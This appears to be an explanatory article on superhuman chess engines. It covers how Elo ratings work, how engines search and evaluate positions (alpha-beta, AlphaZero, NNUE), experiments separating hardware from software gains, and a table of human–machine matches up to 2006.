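# Superhuman chess engines and human competitive chess: the rating gap, how it opened and what it changed

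## How chess strength is measured

Chess programs, known as engines, are so much stronger than people that no human has a realistic chance against the best of them in an even game. The highest rating a human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen of Norway in May 2014, while the strongest engines are rated around 3650 to 3700 on the main lists that rank them. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading engine, says the engine is stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Carlsen whether he could beat his phone at its highest level, Carlsen answered "No, no chance", the Indian news site Onmanorama reported.

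These numbers are all Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo (1903–92), who devised the system. An Elo rating measures playing strength on a scale set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted the system in 1970 and still uses it.

### From a rating difference to a score

A win counts 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the ratings predict. The computer scientist Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the whole system to one assumption: a given rating difference always corresponds to the same expected score. Much follows from that alone. Equal players must expect 0.5 each, the two expected scores must add up to 1, and the curve has to flatten as the gap grows, because nobody can score more than 1. Several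 S-shaped curves meet these conditions. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here E is the player's expected score and D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's is 10^(D/400), so each extra 400 rating points between them multiplies this ratio by ten.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Weaker player's points in 1,000 games | The same points as wins only, or as draws only |
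|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 | 240 wins, or 480 draws |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 | 91 wins, or 182 draws |
| 800 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 wins, or 20 draws |
| 1000 | 0.997 | 3 | 3 wins, or 6 draws |

The last column matters because the formula predicts only points, not how many come from wins and how many from draws. An expected score of 0.76 fits a player who wins 76 games in 100 and loses 24, but also one who wins 52, draws 48 and never loses. Predicting results therefore also requires the share of draws, which depends on how strong the players are. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Berg found that equally rated humans draw 35% to 55% of their games, and that the share rises with their rating. Berg's fitted formula for the chance of a draw gives about 32% for a 2600 player with White against a 2400 player. Combined with an expected score of 0.76, that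 makes 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in 100 games. Engines draw more often: in a 3,000-game test that Schröder posted in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 scored 50.7% against Leela, another leading engine, with 422 wins, 382 losses and 2,196 draws.

Berg gives one possible derivation of the logistic curve in the Elo formula. It assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around a typical level, and that whoever performs better on the day wins. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every player, the result is exactly the Elo formula. On this model, a 2500 player performs between 2229 and 3049 in about 95% of games. As Berg says, the model is crude. It leaves out draws and assumes that a champion's performance varies as much as a club player's.

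A different assumption about the variation gives a different curve. The United States federation began with the normal distribution and later switched to the logistic. FIDE uses a printed table that stays close to the normal curve. The two curves hardly differ for ordinary pairings. At a gap of 200 points, both give the favourite an expected score of 0.76, and at 400 points the table in FIDE (2023) gives 0.92 while the logistic formula gives 0.91. They diverge at large gaps. FIDE's table rounds the favourite's expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735 points. At 800 points, the logistic curve gives the weaker player one point in 100 games, and the normal curve gives about one in 400. Predictions for gaps that large therefore depend partly on the choice of curve, which everyday tournament results do little to test.

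### How a rating changes

After a game, the system compares the result with the prediction and moves the rating part of the way towards it:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the actual score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses K = 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, and for juniors rated below 2300. It uses K = 20 for other players below 2400, and K = 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. If a 2600 player with K = 10 meets a 2400 player, E is 0.76, so the 2600 player gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

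The rule is self-correcting, because a player whose rating is too low keeps scoring above expectation, and the rating climbs until results match predictions. The choice of K is a compromise, since a large K lets a few recent games swing the rating and a small one makes it lag behind real changes in strength. At K = 10, top ratings move slowly. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reported that Carlsen lost almost 20 rating points at an event in Budapest, which means he scored nearly two game points less than expected. He still leads the December 2026 list at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are each 12 rating points behind, a gap that corresponds to less than two extra game points in 100 games.

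### Pools and anchors

The formula uses only the difference D between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would leave each prediction the same. FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". Unlike a running time or a weight lifted, a rating of 2800 has meaning only in relation to the other ratings on the list.

A rating is meaningful only relative to its rating pool, the set of players whose ratings are linked because they play each other. Suppose the chess players on two islands never meet, and each island's rating list averages 1500. Someone rated 1700 on one island should score about 76% against that island's average player, but we can't infer how the same person would do on the other island, where the average player may be far stronger or weaker. If a few players compete on both islands, their results link the two scales, but only as precisely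 as the number of games allows. Ratings can drift apart even between pools whose players often meet. Regan notes a proven drift between FIDE's ratings and those of national federations, including the American one.

A rating list also needs an anchor, a fixed value that sets the level of the whole list. FIDE's list inherits its level from earlier lists, and the rules for newcomers shift it slightly. FIDE calculates a player's first rating from their results against their actual opponents and two imaginary ones rated 1800, counting a draw against each of the two. Someone who draws with five opponents rated 1900 therefore enters the list at 1871. The figure of 1800 is an administrative decision, and a different one would, over the years, shift the level of the ratings that newcomers bring into the pool. Ratings from different decades are also hard to compare. Bobby Fischer's best rating was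 2785 and Carlsen's is 2882, but they played different opponents, and Regan calls suspicions that ratings have inflated over time "unproven".

An engine's rating can vary widely when the pool and the anchor change. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess with rearranged starting positions. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rates the same version at 3612 for ordinary chess, running on a single processor. The 481-point difference between the highest and lowest of these ratings does not represent a loss of strength. Developers tend to describe progress as a rating difference, as when Stockfish (2026) announced version 19 as up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

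### How well the formula predicts human games

Berg ran the largest of these tests, on about 2.1 million tournament games played after 1990 between people rated 2000 or higher. For each game, Berg subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. The clearest error arose because the formula doesn't account for who moves first. White scored about 4 more points per 100 games than predicted, an advantage equivalent to 35 rating points. Adding 35 points to the rating of every player with White brought the average error to zero.

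A second error is that underdogs score more than the formula predicts, and this error grows with the rating gap. Berg estimates that at a gap of 417 points it cancels the advantage of the first move, so a favourite with White scores only what the plain formula predicts. For a 2400 player with White against Carlsen, then rated 2872, the formula predicts about 6 points in 100 games and Berg's fitted model about 15. Berg warns that the estimate may be less accurate for players of Carlsen's calibre, who are at the edge of the data and seldom meet opponents rated so far below them.

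Regan reports a milder form of the same tendency, with favourites by 200 points scoring under 75%, and attributes it to uncertainty in the ratings. Suppose two players are rated 200 points apart, but the true gap is equally likely to be 100 or 300. The favourite's expected scores for those gaps are 0.64 and 0.85, which average 0.745, a little below the 0.76 implied by the rated gap. The average is lower because the expected-score curve flattens as the gap grows, so a true gap 100 points smaller than rated lowers the favourite's expected score more than one 100 points larger raises it.

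There is less data on the widest rating gaps. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, who collected games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. Every gap exceeded 600 points. In 199 such games from January 2022 to April 2023, the favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The logistic formula predicts 97% at a gap of 600 points and 99% at 800, while FIDE's table gives 98% to 100% over the same range. The favourites scored less than either predicts, which agrees in direction with Berg's result, but the seven points they dropped are too few to judge a curve reliably.

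FIDE used to treat any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so a grandmaster gained at least 0.8 rating points for every win, however weak the opponent. Nakamura gained nine points this way from 11 wins at two American state events in 2025. FIDE removed the cap for the highest-rated players from October 2025. Sonas calculates that a grandmaster scoring a typical 12.5 out of 13 against much weaker opponents used to gain 5 points and now loses 5. He suggests that a cap of 500 or 600 points would have matched real results better.

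Among humans, the formula is accurate to within a few points per 100 games for ordinary pairings, but it overestimates the favourite's score when the rating gap is very wide. The same may not be true when a person plays an engine, because Berg found the opposite in games between engines, where the higher-rated side did slightly better than predicted.

### Titles and time limits

Grandmaster is the highest title FIDE awards, and players hold it for life. To earn it, a player must reach a rating of 2500 at some point and achieve a set of strong tournament results called norms. International master, the title below it, requires a rating of 2400. Players use "master" loosely for anyone above 2200.

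Classical chess means games with hours of thinking time per player. FIDE's regulations have required games that count towards the standard rating to give each player at least 120 minutes if either is rated 2400 or more, 90 minutes if either is rated 1800 or more, and 60 minutes otherwise, assuming a 60-move game. On the same assumption, rapid games give each player more than 10 minutes but less than 60, and blitz games give 10 minutes or less. FIDE keeps a separate rating for each of the three, and strength in one does not carry over perfectly to another. The organisers of a new competition called Total Chess have proposed a single combined rating, which ChessBase's *Total Chess proposes unified rating system* (2026) describes as still subject to testing and consultation.

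FIDE is also starting to count faster games as classical chess. Since January 2026 it has allowed some events at 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move (75 minutes over 60 moves) to count as standard. According to ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026), FIDE plans to admit 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move without special approval. Carlsen's losses in Budapest came in the event's "Fast Classic" section, so the human classical rating list already mixes slower and faster games.

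### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People who call a chess program superhuman may mean that it has beaten the world champion, that it reliably beats the best humans, or that it cannot lose.

Beating the champion once is the weakest of these claims. Because draws are so common at the top level, an equal opponent wins roughly one game in four, and on the figures above a player 200 points weaker still wins about 8 in 100. A single win, or a win in a short match like the one between IBM's computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov in 1997, is good evidence that a machine plays near the champion's level, but it does not establish which of the two is stronger.

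How reliably one player beats another depends as much on the number of games as on the Elo gap. The 2600 player in the earlier example wins 60% of single games against a 2400 player, but more than 99% of 12-game matches if the games are independent. There is no agreed threshold for a reliable advantage, but few would dispute that 800 points is enough, since the weaker side can expect only about two draws in 100 games.

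Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance, so every position is won, drawn or lost with best play. Nearly everyone who has studied the question believes the starting position is a draw, as computer scientists have proved for checkers. If so, a perfect player would never lose, but could not force a win against an opponent who made no serious mistake. A high rating is different from perfect play. A player who drew every game would also never lose, but the Elo formula would give that player the average rating of the opposition.

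Today's engines reliably beat people, but they do not play perfectly. A game begins with 32 pieces, and complete tables of best play exist only for positions with up to seven, so an engine has to estimate in positions with more. In Schröder's test, Stockfish 18 lost 382 of 3,000 games. Some of those losses may be due more to the openings than to the engine. Testers commonly start such games from preset positions that already favour one side, and in this test White won 731 games and Black only 73.

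## How engines choose moves, and what made them stronger

Chess engines have chosen their moves in broadly the same way since the 1950s. An engine lists the legal moves, follows each one through the possible replies, scores the positions at the end of those lines and works backwards to the move with the best guaranteed outcome. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) dates the first discussion of computer chess to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Alan Turing soon devised an algorithm that looked only two moves ahead and took 15 to 30 minutes a move to work through by hand.

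### From legal moves to a decision

Modern engines store the board as a set of 64-bit numbers, with one bit for each square and a separate number for each kind of piece. A 64-bit processor can then work out a rook's possible moves in a few operations. Regan notes that such tricks reduced the advantage of machines with the rules of chess built into their chips.

A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and each leads to a position with about as many replies. At 35 moves per position, there are 1,225 possible sequences after one move by each side, about 1.5 million after two moves each and more than 2 trillion after four. Programmers measure search depth in plies. One ply is a move by one side, so four moves each is eight plies.

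An engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies its evaluation function. For decades this was a formula that people wrote by hand. It counted material in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with a knight or bishop worth 300 to 350, a rook around 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. It then adjusted the total for features such as weak pawns, king safety and how freely the pieces could move.

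The engine passes these values back up the tree by a rule called minimax. If positive numbers favour White, a position with White to move takes the highest value among the positions White can reach, and a position with Black to move takes the lowest value Black can reach, because the engine assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Once every legal move in the current position has a value, the engine plays the move with the best value for its side.

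Stopping the search at a fixed depth can give absurd results. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a pawn, the material count shows an extra pawn even when the next move would capture the queen. Engines therefore extend lines that end in captures or checks until the position is quiet. This can still fail, as in a position Regan describes where White comes out of a long series of checks and captures with an advantage that an evaluation function would score at six or seven pawns. The position looks quiet because nothing is under attack, but Black can draw by moving the king to attack White's bishop and knight at once, which wins one of them.

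### Skipping branches safely

An engine can reach the same decision as minimax without examining every position. The method is called alpha-beta search. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The engine examines them in order, from left to right and top to bottom, and finds these values in pawns:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of White's move |
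|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | skipped | skipped | −0.2 or lower |
| C | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

After move A, Black's best reply leaves White with +0.3, so White is sure of at least that much. Black's first reply to B leads to −0.2, so the engine can drop B without examining the other two replies. Black would not play a reply worth +9 to White, and one worth −9 would only make B worse. The engine examines seven positions instead of nine and still finds C, the move that full minimax would choose.

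Alpha-beta search is named for two limits that it updates as it runs. Alpha is the value the side to move has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the most the opponent will allow. A line whose value falls outside these limits cannot affect the decision.

The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If it had started with C and always tried Black's best reply first, one reply would have ruled out A and another would have ruled out B, so five positions would have been enough. In large trees, ideal ordering cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root of the full count. Searching eight plies with 35 moves at each then requires about 3 million positions instead of 2 trillion. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, so the engine can look about twice as deep in the same time.

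An engine gets close to the ideal order by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and using the best moves from each round to order the next. It also gives priority to any move that refuted a neighbouring line. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so the engine stores the positions it has searched and their values in a large table in memory, called the hash table. When a position turns up again, the engine can use the stored value instead of repeating the search.

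### Searching some moves less deeply

Alpha-beta alone never changes the result of a search to a given depth. Further progress required methods that give up that guarantee. Regan credits much of the gain from software to two of them, the null move and late move reductions.

The null move relies on moving being nearly always better than passing. The engine lets one side pass and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, a real move should do at least as well, and the engine abandons the branch. The reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the player's position worse. Such positions arise mostly in endgames, where an engine can detect the risk and turn the method off.

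With late move reductions, the engine searches the first few moves in its ordering, which looked best in the previous round, to full depth and the rest several plies less deeply. It may therefore miss a strong but surprising move late in the list until a later round, but each extra ply multiplies the work by less than 2. If the engine can search a billion positions, a factor of 6 allows a depth of between 11 and 12 plies, while a factor of 2 allows about 30, though with many gaps.

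In an experiment from 2014 that Regan cites, a new engine on a smartphone heavily defeated a ten-year-old one running on hardware fifty times faster, which suggests that searching more thoroughly is not enough to exploit those gaps. The added depth also helps in positions once thought to require understanding rather than calculation. The position that Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec judged hardest in the set of 24 they devised in the late 1970s depends on a subtle point of pawn structure. Stockfish 8 settles on the right move only at a depth of 26 plies, but it gets there within 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC.

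### Testing changes over thousands of games

Most changes to an engine have drawbacks as well as benefits. Skipping more moves lets the engine search deeper but makes it overlook more, and a more detailed evaluation function takes longer to compute. Since nobody can reliably predict the net effect, developers test a change by having the new version play the old one.

Most improvements are tiny, so measuring them takes many games. A change worth 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%, or three extra points in 1,000 games, and luck easily hides that. The testing site NCM plays each new development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against Stockfish 15. In one batch of 4,000 games, the newer version won 1,628, lost 437 and drew 1,935, which put it 106.7 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error of 4.7 either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of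 games, so playing all 20,000 reduces it to about 2.

In 2013 the programmer Gary Linscott created Fishtest, a system through which volunteers lend their computers to the Stockfish project to test changes to the engine. It applies a statistical test as the games come in and ends the trial when the evidence for or against a change is strong enough. The games have to be short, often about 30 seconds per player, because long ones would take too much computer time. They also need varied starting positions, or the same few games would recur. For version 16.1, the project introduced a set of openings ten times larger than the previous one, drawn from the game database of the website Lichess.

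With Fishtest, Stockfish's developers no longer had to know why an idea should work, and many small gains that no one could have detected by watching games added up to large ones.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games or a handwritten evaluation. For any position, its large neural network gave a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result.

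AlphaZero replaced alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves that have scored well, that its neural network rates as likely, or that earlier passes have seldom tried. When the pass reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the average score of every move along the path. After many thousands of passes, the program plays the move it has visited most often. Its search concentrates on a few promising lines from the start, whereas alpha-beta has to refute every alternative.

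The network learned from games that AlphaZero played against itself, beginning with random play. After each batch of games, DeepMind's training process adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its forecasts closer to the actual results. The network plays better with search than alone, so the search's moves were better training targets than the network's own move probabilities. The improved network then made the next searches better.

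In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to DeepMind's paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero ran on special processors suited to neural networks, so this almost 900-fold gap does not measure the difference in computing power. The same method also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, treats this generality as AlphaZero's main novelty, because the strongest earlier programs had relied on methods specific to one game.

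### NNUE

AlphaZero's network was too slow for alpha-beta search, which depends on evaluating many millions of positions. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu devised a network for shogi engines that was small and fast enough for this kind of search. It is called NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse.

The efficiency comes from the first layer. It holds a list of numbers for each combination of a piece and a square, and adds together the lists for all the pieces on the board. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the engine subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the one for a knight on f3. With 30 pieces, that means two operations instead of 30. A king move takes more computation, because the lists depend on where the king stands and the engine has to recompute the whole sum. The later layers are small enough to compute quickly.

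A programmer using the name Nodchip built NNUE into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept, according to the reference page *Stockfish NNUE*. The network made the engine stronger even though it roughly halved its speed. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports that the speed fell from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, compared with 40,000 for Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design. By August 2020, tests on Fishtest showed NNUE at least 80 points ahead of the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish used the network in the next season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading competition for engines, and *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes great anticipation about how much difference it would make.

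The advantage then grew. The handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the Lichess study *SF wiki exploration*, and the developers deleted it in August 2023. Version 16.1 added a second, smaller network that quickly evaluates positions where one side is clearly ahead. Stockfish took the idea of a learned evaluation from AlphaZero's generation of programs, but it still runs an alpha-beta search with all its reductions.

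### How much came from faster computers

While programmers were making these improvements, computers became thousands of times faster. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, was built for speed, with 480 custom chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of the goals behind Deep Blue's predecessor was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, the Bell Labs chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. The Deep Blue team estimated that every tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points.

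Historical data seem to support the emphasis on speed. Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

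This is a correlation, however, and the programs in the data improved as the computers got faster. A statistical fit cannot easily separate the two effects. The 242 points therefore reflect the combined effect of ten times the computing power and newer programs, not what an unchanged program would gain from a faster computer. Measuring that gain requires running the same program on old and new computers.

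### A modern engine on a 1996 computer

In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes buying a used desktop computer with 64 MB of memory and a 200 MHz Intel Pentium Pro, a processor released in November 1995. The machine would have cost four or five thousand dollars when new. It boots from a floppy disk into a minimal operating system that only runs a chess program and connects it to the network. Language models wrote the code at Carlini's direction.

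Carlini tested the original version of Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996 with public source code, on the Pentium Pro and on a modern Ryzen 7 processor. Carlini then added modern methods step by step, including late move reductions, better handling of captures at the end of a line and an NNUE network, and tested the upgraded version on the Pentium Pro.

In the other experiment, Carlini ported Stockfish itself to the old machine. Notarianni (2026), in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi*, identifies the version as Stockfish 17. The port had to use 32-bit arithmetic and fit into 64 MB. Carlini first tested a direct port, then one with the search adjusted and tuned for the Pentium.

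| Program | Computer | 1 second a move | 10 seconds a move | 30 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, direct port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned port | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

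The highest rating Carlini measured is 3180, at 30 seconds a move. His main estimate, about 3300 at classical speed, is an extrapolation, because one old computer cannot play enough long games. Carlini estimates that a classical game allows about six minutes a move, counting time spent thinking on the opponent's turn, and that each tripling of the time adds 70 points. This gives about 3350, which he lowers to 3300 to allow for diminishing returns.

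The gain of 70 points per tripling of time was measured only between 10 and 30 seconds. Between 1 and 10 seconds the tuned Stockfish gained 263 points, or about 125 per tripling, so the returns were already shrinking. If they kept shrinking at the same rate, the rating at six minutes would be about 3270, still close to Carlini's figure. The conclusion about Kasparov hardly depends on this extrapolation, because even the measured rating of 3180 implies an expected score of 90% against his rating of about 2800, provided that engine and human ratings are on the same scale. As Notarianni points out, the comparison is hypothetical, since the machine has not played Kasparov.

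Carlini also attributes most of the progress since 1996, 720 of 1,335 rating points, to programming. The calculation uses ratings at one second a move. Modern methods raised Crafty's rating on the old computer from 1999 to 2718, a gain of 719. The modern processor raised the unmodified Crafty's rating from 1999 to 2614, a gain of 615. Software therefore accounts for 54% of the combined gain of 1,334.

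The total is thus the sum of two separate gains from the same starting point, not the measured strength of the upgraded Crafty on the Ryzen. That combination would be rated about 3334 if the gains simply added up, but they probably don't. Ten times as much thinking time added 384 points to the old Crafty but only 256 to the upgraded one, and a faster processor acts much like extra time. If the true combined gain were 1,200 points, software's share would depend on which gain is counted first. Counting hardware's 615 points first leaves 585 for software, or 49%, while counting software's 719 first gives it 60%.

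The error margins make the split between hardware and software even less certain. The old Crafty on the new processor and the upgraded Crafty on the old one are 104 points apart, and the margin on that difference is also about 100 points if the errors are independent. At one second a move, hardware and software progress therefore added roughly the same playing strength, with software probably adding more.

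Carlini's match between the generations gives a clearer result because it compares software and hardware gains directly. Over 100 games, a modern engine on the Pentium Pro won 78, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware. That score of 86.5 out of 100 corresponds to a gap of about 320 rating points. In this match, three decades of better programming made more difference than faster processors did over the same period. But the match tested only one old program, and a different one might have made better use of the new hardware.

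### The same question with other engines

Earlier experiments by hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong, show how much the answer varies. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), hippke had Stockfish 8 play slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. Based on the results, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's 2850 rating on a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016 and has no neural network, so NNUE did not contribute to this result.

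These were simulations on a modern computer, whose results hippke converted to calendar years using general measures of processor speed. In July 2021 hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using the number of positions per second that Stockfish actually reached on old processors. This moved the date at which Stockfish would have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached that level around 2006, so the advantage from software was about ten years. hippke warned that the matching of speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and that unmodified Stockfish would waste some of an old machine's power. Carlini's port supports the second warning, since tuning for the Pentium added 350 points at one second per move.

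The rerun also measured how much strength Stockfish 8 loses as computing power shrinks. In this selection from hippke's results, each row has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold increase in speed adds 899 rating points to a very slow computer but 97 to a fast one, so the gain per doubling is not constant. Belle's designers saw the beginning of this effect around 1980, when their machine gained about 200 points for each extra ply of search at first, but less beyond seven plies.

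*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) tested old programs on new machines. One comparison covered the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, when the speed of a good desktop processor rose about eightfold. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times its usual computing power to match Stockfish 13, and eight times the power closed 189 points of the rating gap between them. Hardware therefore accounts for half of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list, but 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play only each other. Software's share is 50% or 70%, depending on which list is used. The games were also short, at 30 seconds or less.

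hippke's longer comparison used Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. In a first attempt, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but gave no way of estimating by how much. hippke then rented a faster server and played 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13 on equal hardware. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 points behind, with a margin of 63. Counting back from a rating of 3630 for Stockfish gives Rebel 2689 on the modern machine, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. About 200 times the computing power had added only 274 points. The full distance from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish on the modern machine is 1,215 points, so hippke credits hardware with 23% and software with 77%.

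The weak point is that Rebel's 2415 comes from a 1996 Swedish list and Stockfish's 3630 from a different, recent one. If the two scales differ by 100 points, hardware's share could be as low as 16% or as high as 28%, which would still leave software with the larger share.

Carlini's 54% and hippke's 77% differ partly because they were calculated differently. hippke credits hardware only with what it adds to the old program, and credits software with the rest, including anything new programs gain from fast machines. Carlini measures both gains from the old program on the old machine and adds them together. Applying hippke's method to Carlini's Crafty, with modern Stockfish at roughly 3700, gives hardware 615 of about 1,700 points, or 36%, and software 64%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from speed. Extra computing power adds a lot when Crafty has one second a move on a slow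 computer, as in Carlini's test, but little at the 17.5 million positions a move that hippke gave Rebel.

### It depends on the target

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose questions prompted hippke's 2021 experiments, argued that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the level of play one wants to reach. He used hippke's data to ask how cheaply a later team could have matched Fritz, the program that won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995.

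Modern algorithms would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used, and modern hardware would have let it win for far less than a thousandth of what the winner's computing power cost. By that measure, hardware progress matters several times more than better algorithms. But reaching the strength of 2015 engines required new software, because the old algorithms gain so little from extra computing power at that level that no realistic amount would have been enough.

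Another commenter, replying to Christiano, put the same point as a deliberately crude formula, in which a program's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of its computing power, plus steady progress in software:

rating = log(log C) + t

Here C is computing power and t is time, in units chosen to remove the constants. If computing power grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then log C is t and the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where the 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware contributes more when t is below 1. Its contribution later dwindles, even though computers keep getting faster at the same rate, because each doubling of computing power adds less to the rating. The commenter fitted the curve by eye, but its shape agrees with hippke's table.

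hippke's other measurements agree too. Stockfish 13 needed about 800 times less time than Rebel to play at the same level on the same computer, and the level in question was that of Rebel on a modern machine, well above what Rebel reached in the 1990s. Christiano's saving of 50 times applied to the lower target. The comparison involves different engines, so the two numbers do not form a precise trend, but they differ in the direction that the argument predicts. A percentage split between hardware and software therefore has no meaning until someone states the starting point and the target.

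### Software that modern computers helped to make

All of these experiments count the computing power an engine uses while it plays but leave out the power used to develop it, so they could overstate the contribution of software. Neural networks and mass testing are improvements in programming, but both depended on computers that did not exist in 1996.

The objection does not hold for running the finished program. In 2020, hippke found that Leela, with its large network, was less suited to slow processors than Stockfish 8, and suspected that later algorithms would bring little further improvement on very old machines. But Carlini's upgraded Crafty includes an NNUE network, whose small size and quick updates suit a 1996 processor well, and it plays at 2718 with one second a move and 64 MB of memory.

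The objection is much stronger when applied to creating the program. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's training games. NNUE needs far less computing power, but its networks still learn from very large numbers of positions that engines have already searched. Testing also takes a lot of computing. NCM's computers search about 580,000 positions a second and take almost seven hours to play 4,000 games. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second, according to hippke. At that speed, the same number of Pentiums would have needed nearly four weeks to search as many positions and test one version once.

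Christiano chose Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, to keep the computing power used in development from distorting the comparison. By hippke's estimate, it would still have matched Kasparov on a 1997 desktop computer. But leaving out neural networks removes only part of the distortion, because Stockfish 8 came after three years of Fishtest, in which modern computers played the games used to decide which of its rules and settings to keep. The search methods could have been invented and used without any of this testing. A programmer in 1996 with today's source code and network file could have run them on a good desktop machine, but one with only the ideas would have had to do the tuning and training on computers about a hundred times slower.

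## The matches between people and machines

From the 1980s until 2009, strong players regularly played chess machines with no extra pieces or time for either side. The engines of those years were much weaker than today's, and for more than a decade either side could win. The table lists the main events, with the human score first.

| Date and place | People | Machines | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
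| October 1989, New York | Kasparov | Deep Thought, six processors | 2 | 2–0 |
| February 1996, Philadelphia | Kasparov | Deep Blue, about 100 million positions a second | 6 | 4–2 |
| May 1997, New York | Kasparov | Deep Blue, about 200 million positions a second | 6 | 2½–3½ |
| October 2002, Bahrain | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 8 | 4–4 |
| Early 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior, 3 million positions a second | 6 | 3–3 |
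| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz, four Intel Xeon processors | 4 | 2–2 |
| October 2004, Bilbao | Topalov, Ponomariov, Karjakin | Hydra, Deep Junior, Fritz 8 | 12 | 3½–8½ |
| June 2005, London | Adams | Hydra, 64 processors | 6 | ½–5½ |
| November 2005, Bilbao | Khalifman, Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov | Hydra, Deep Junior, Fritz 9 | 12 | 4–8 |
| November–December 2006, Bonn | Kramnik | Deep Fritz 10, two Intel Xeon processors | 6 | 2–4 |
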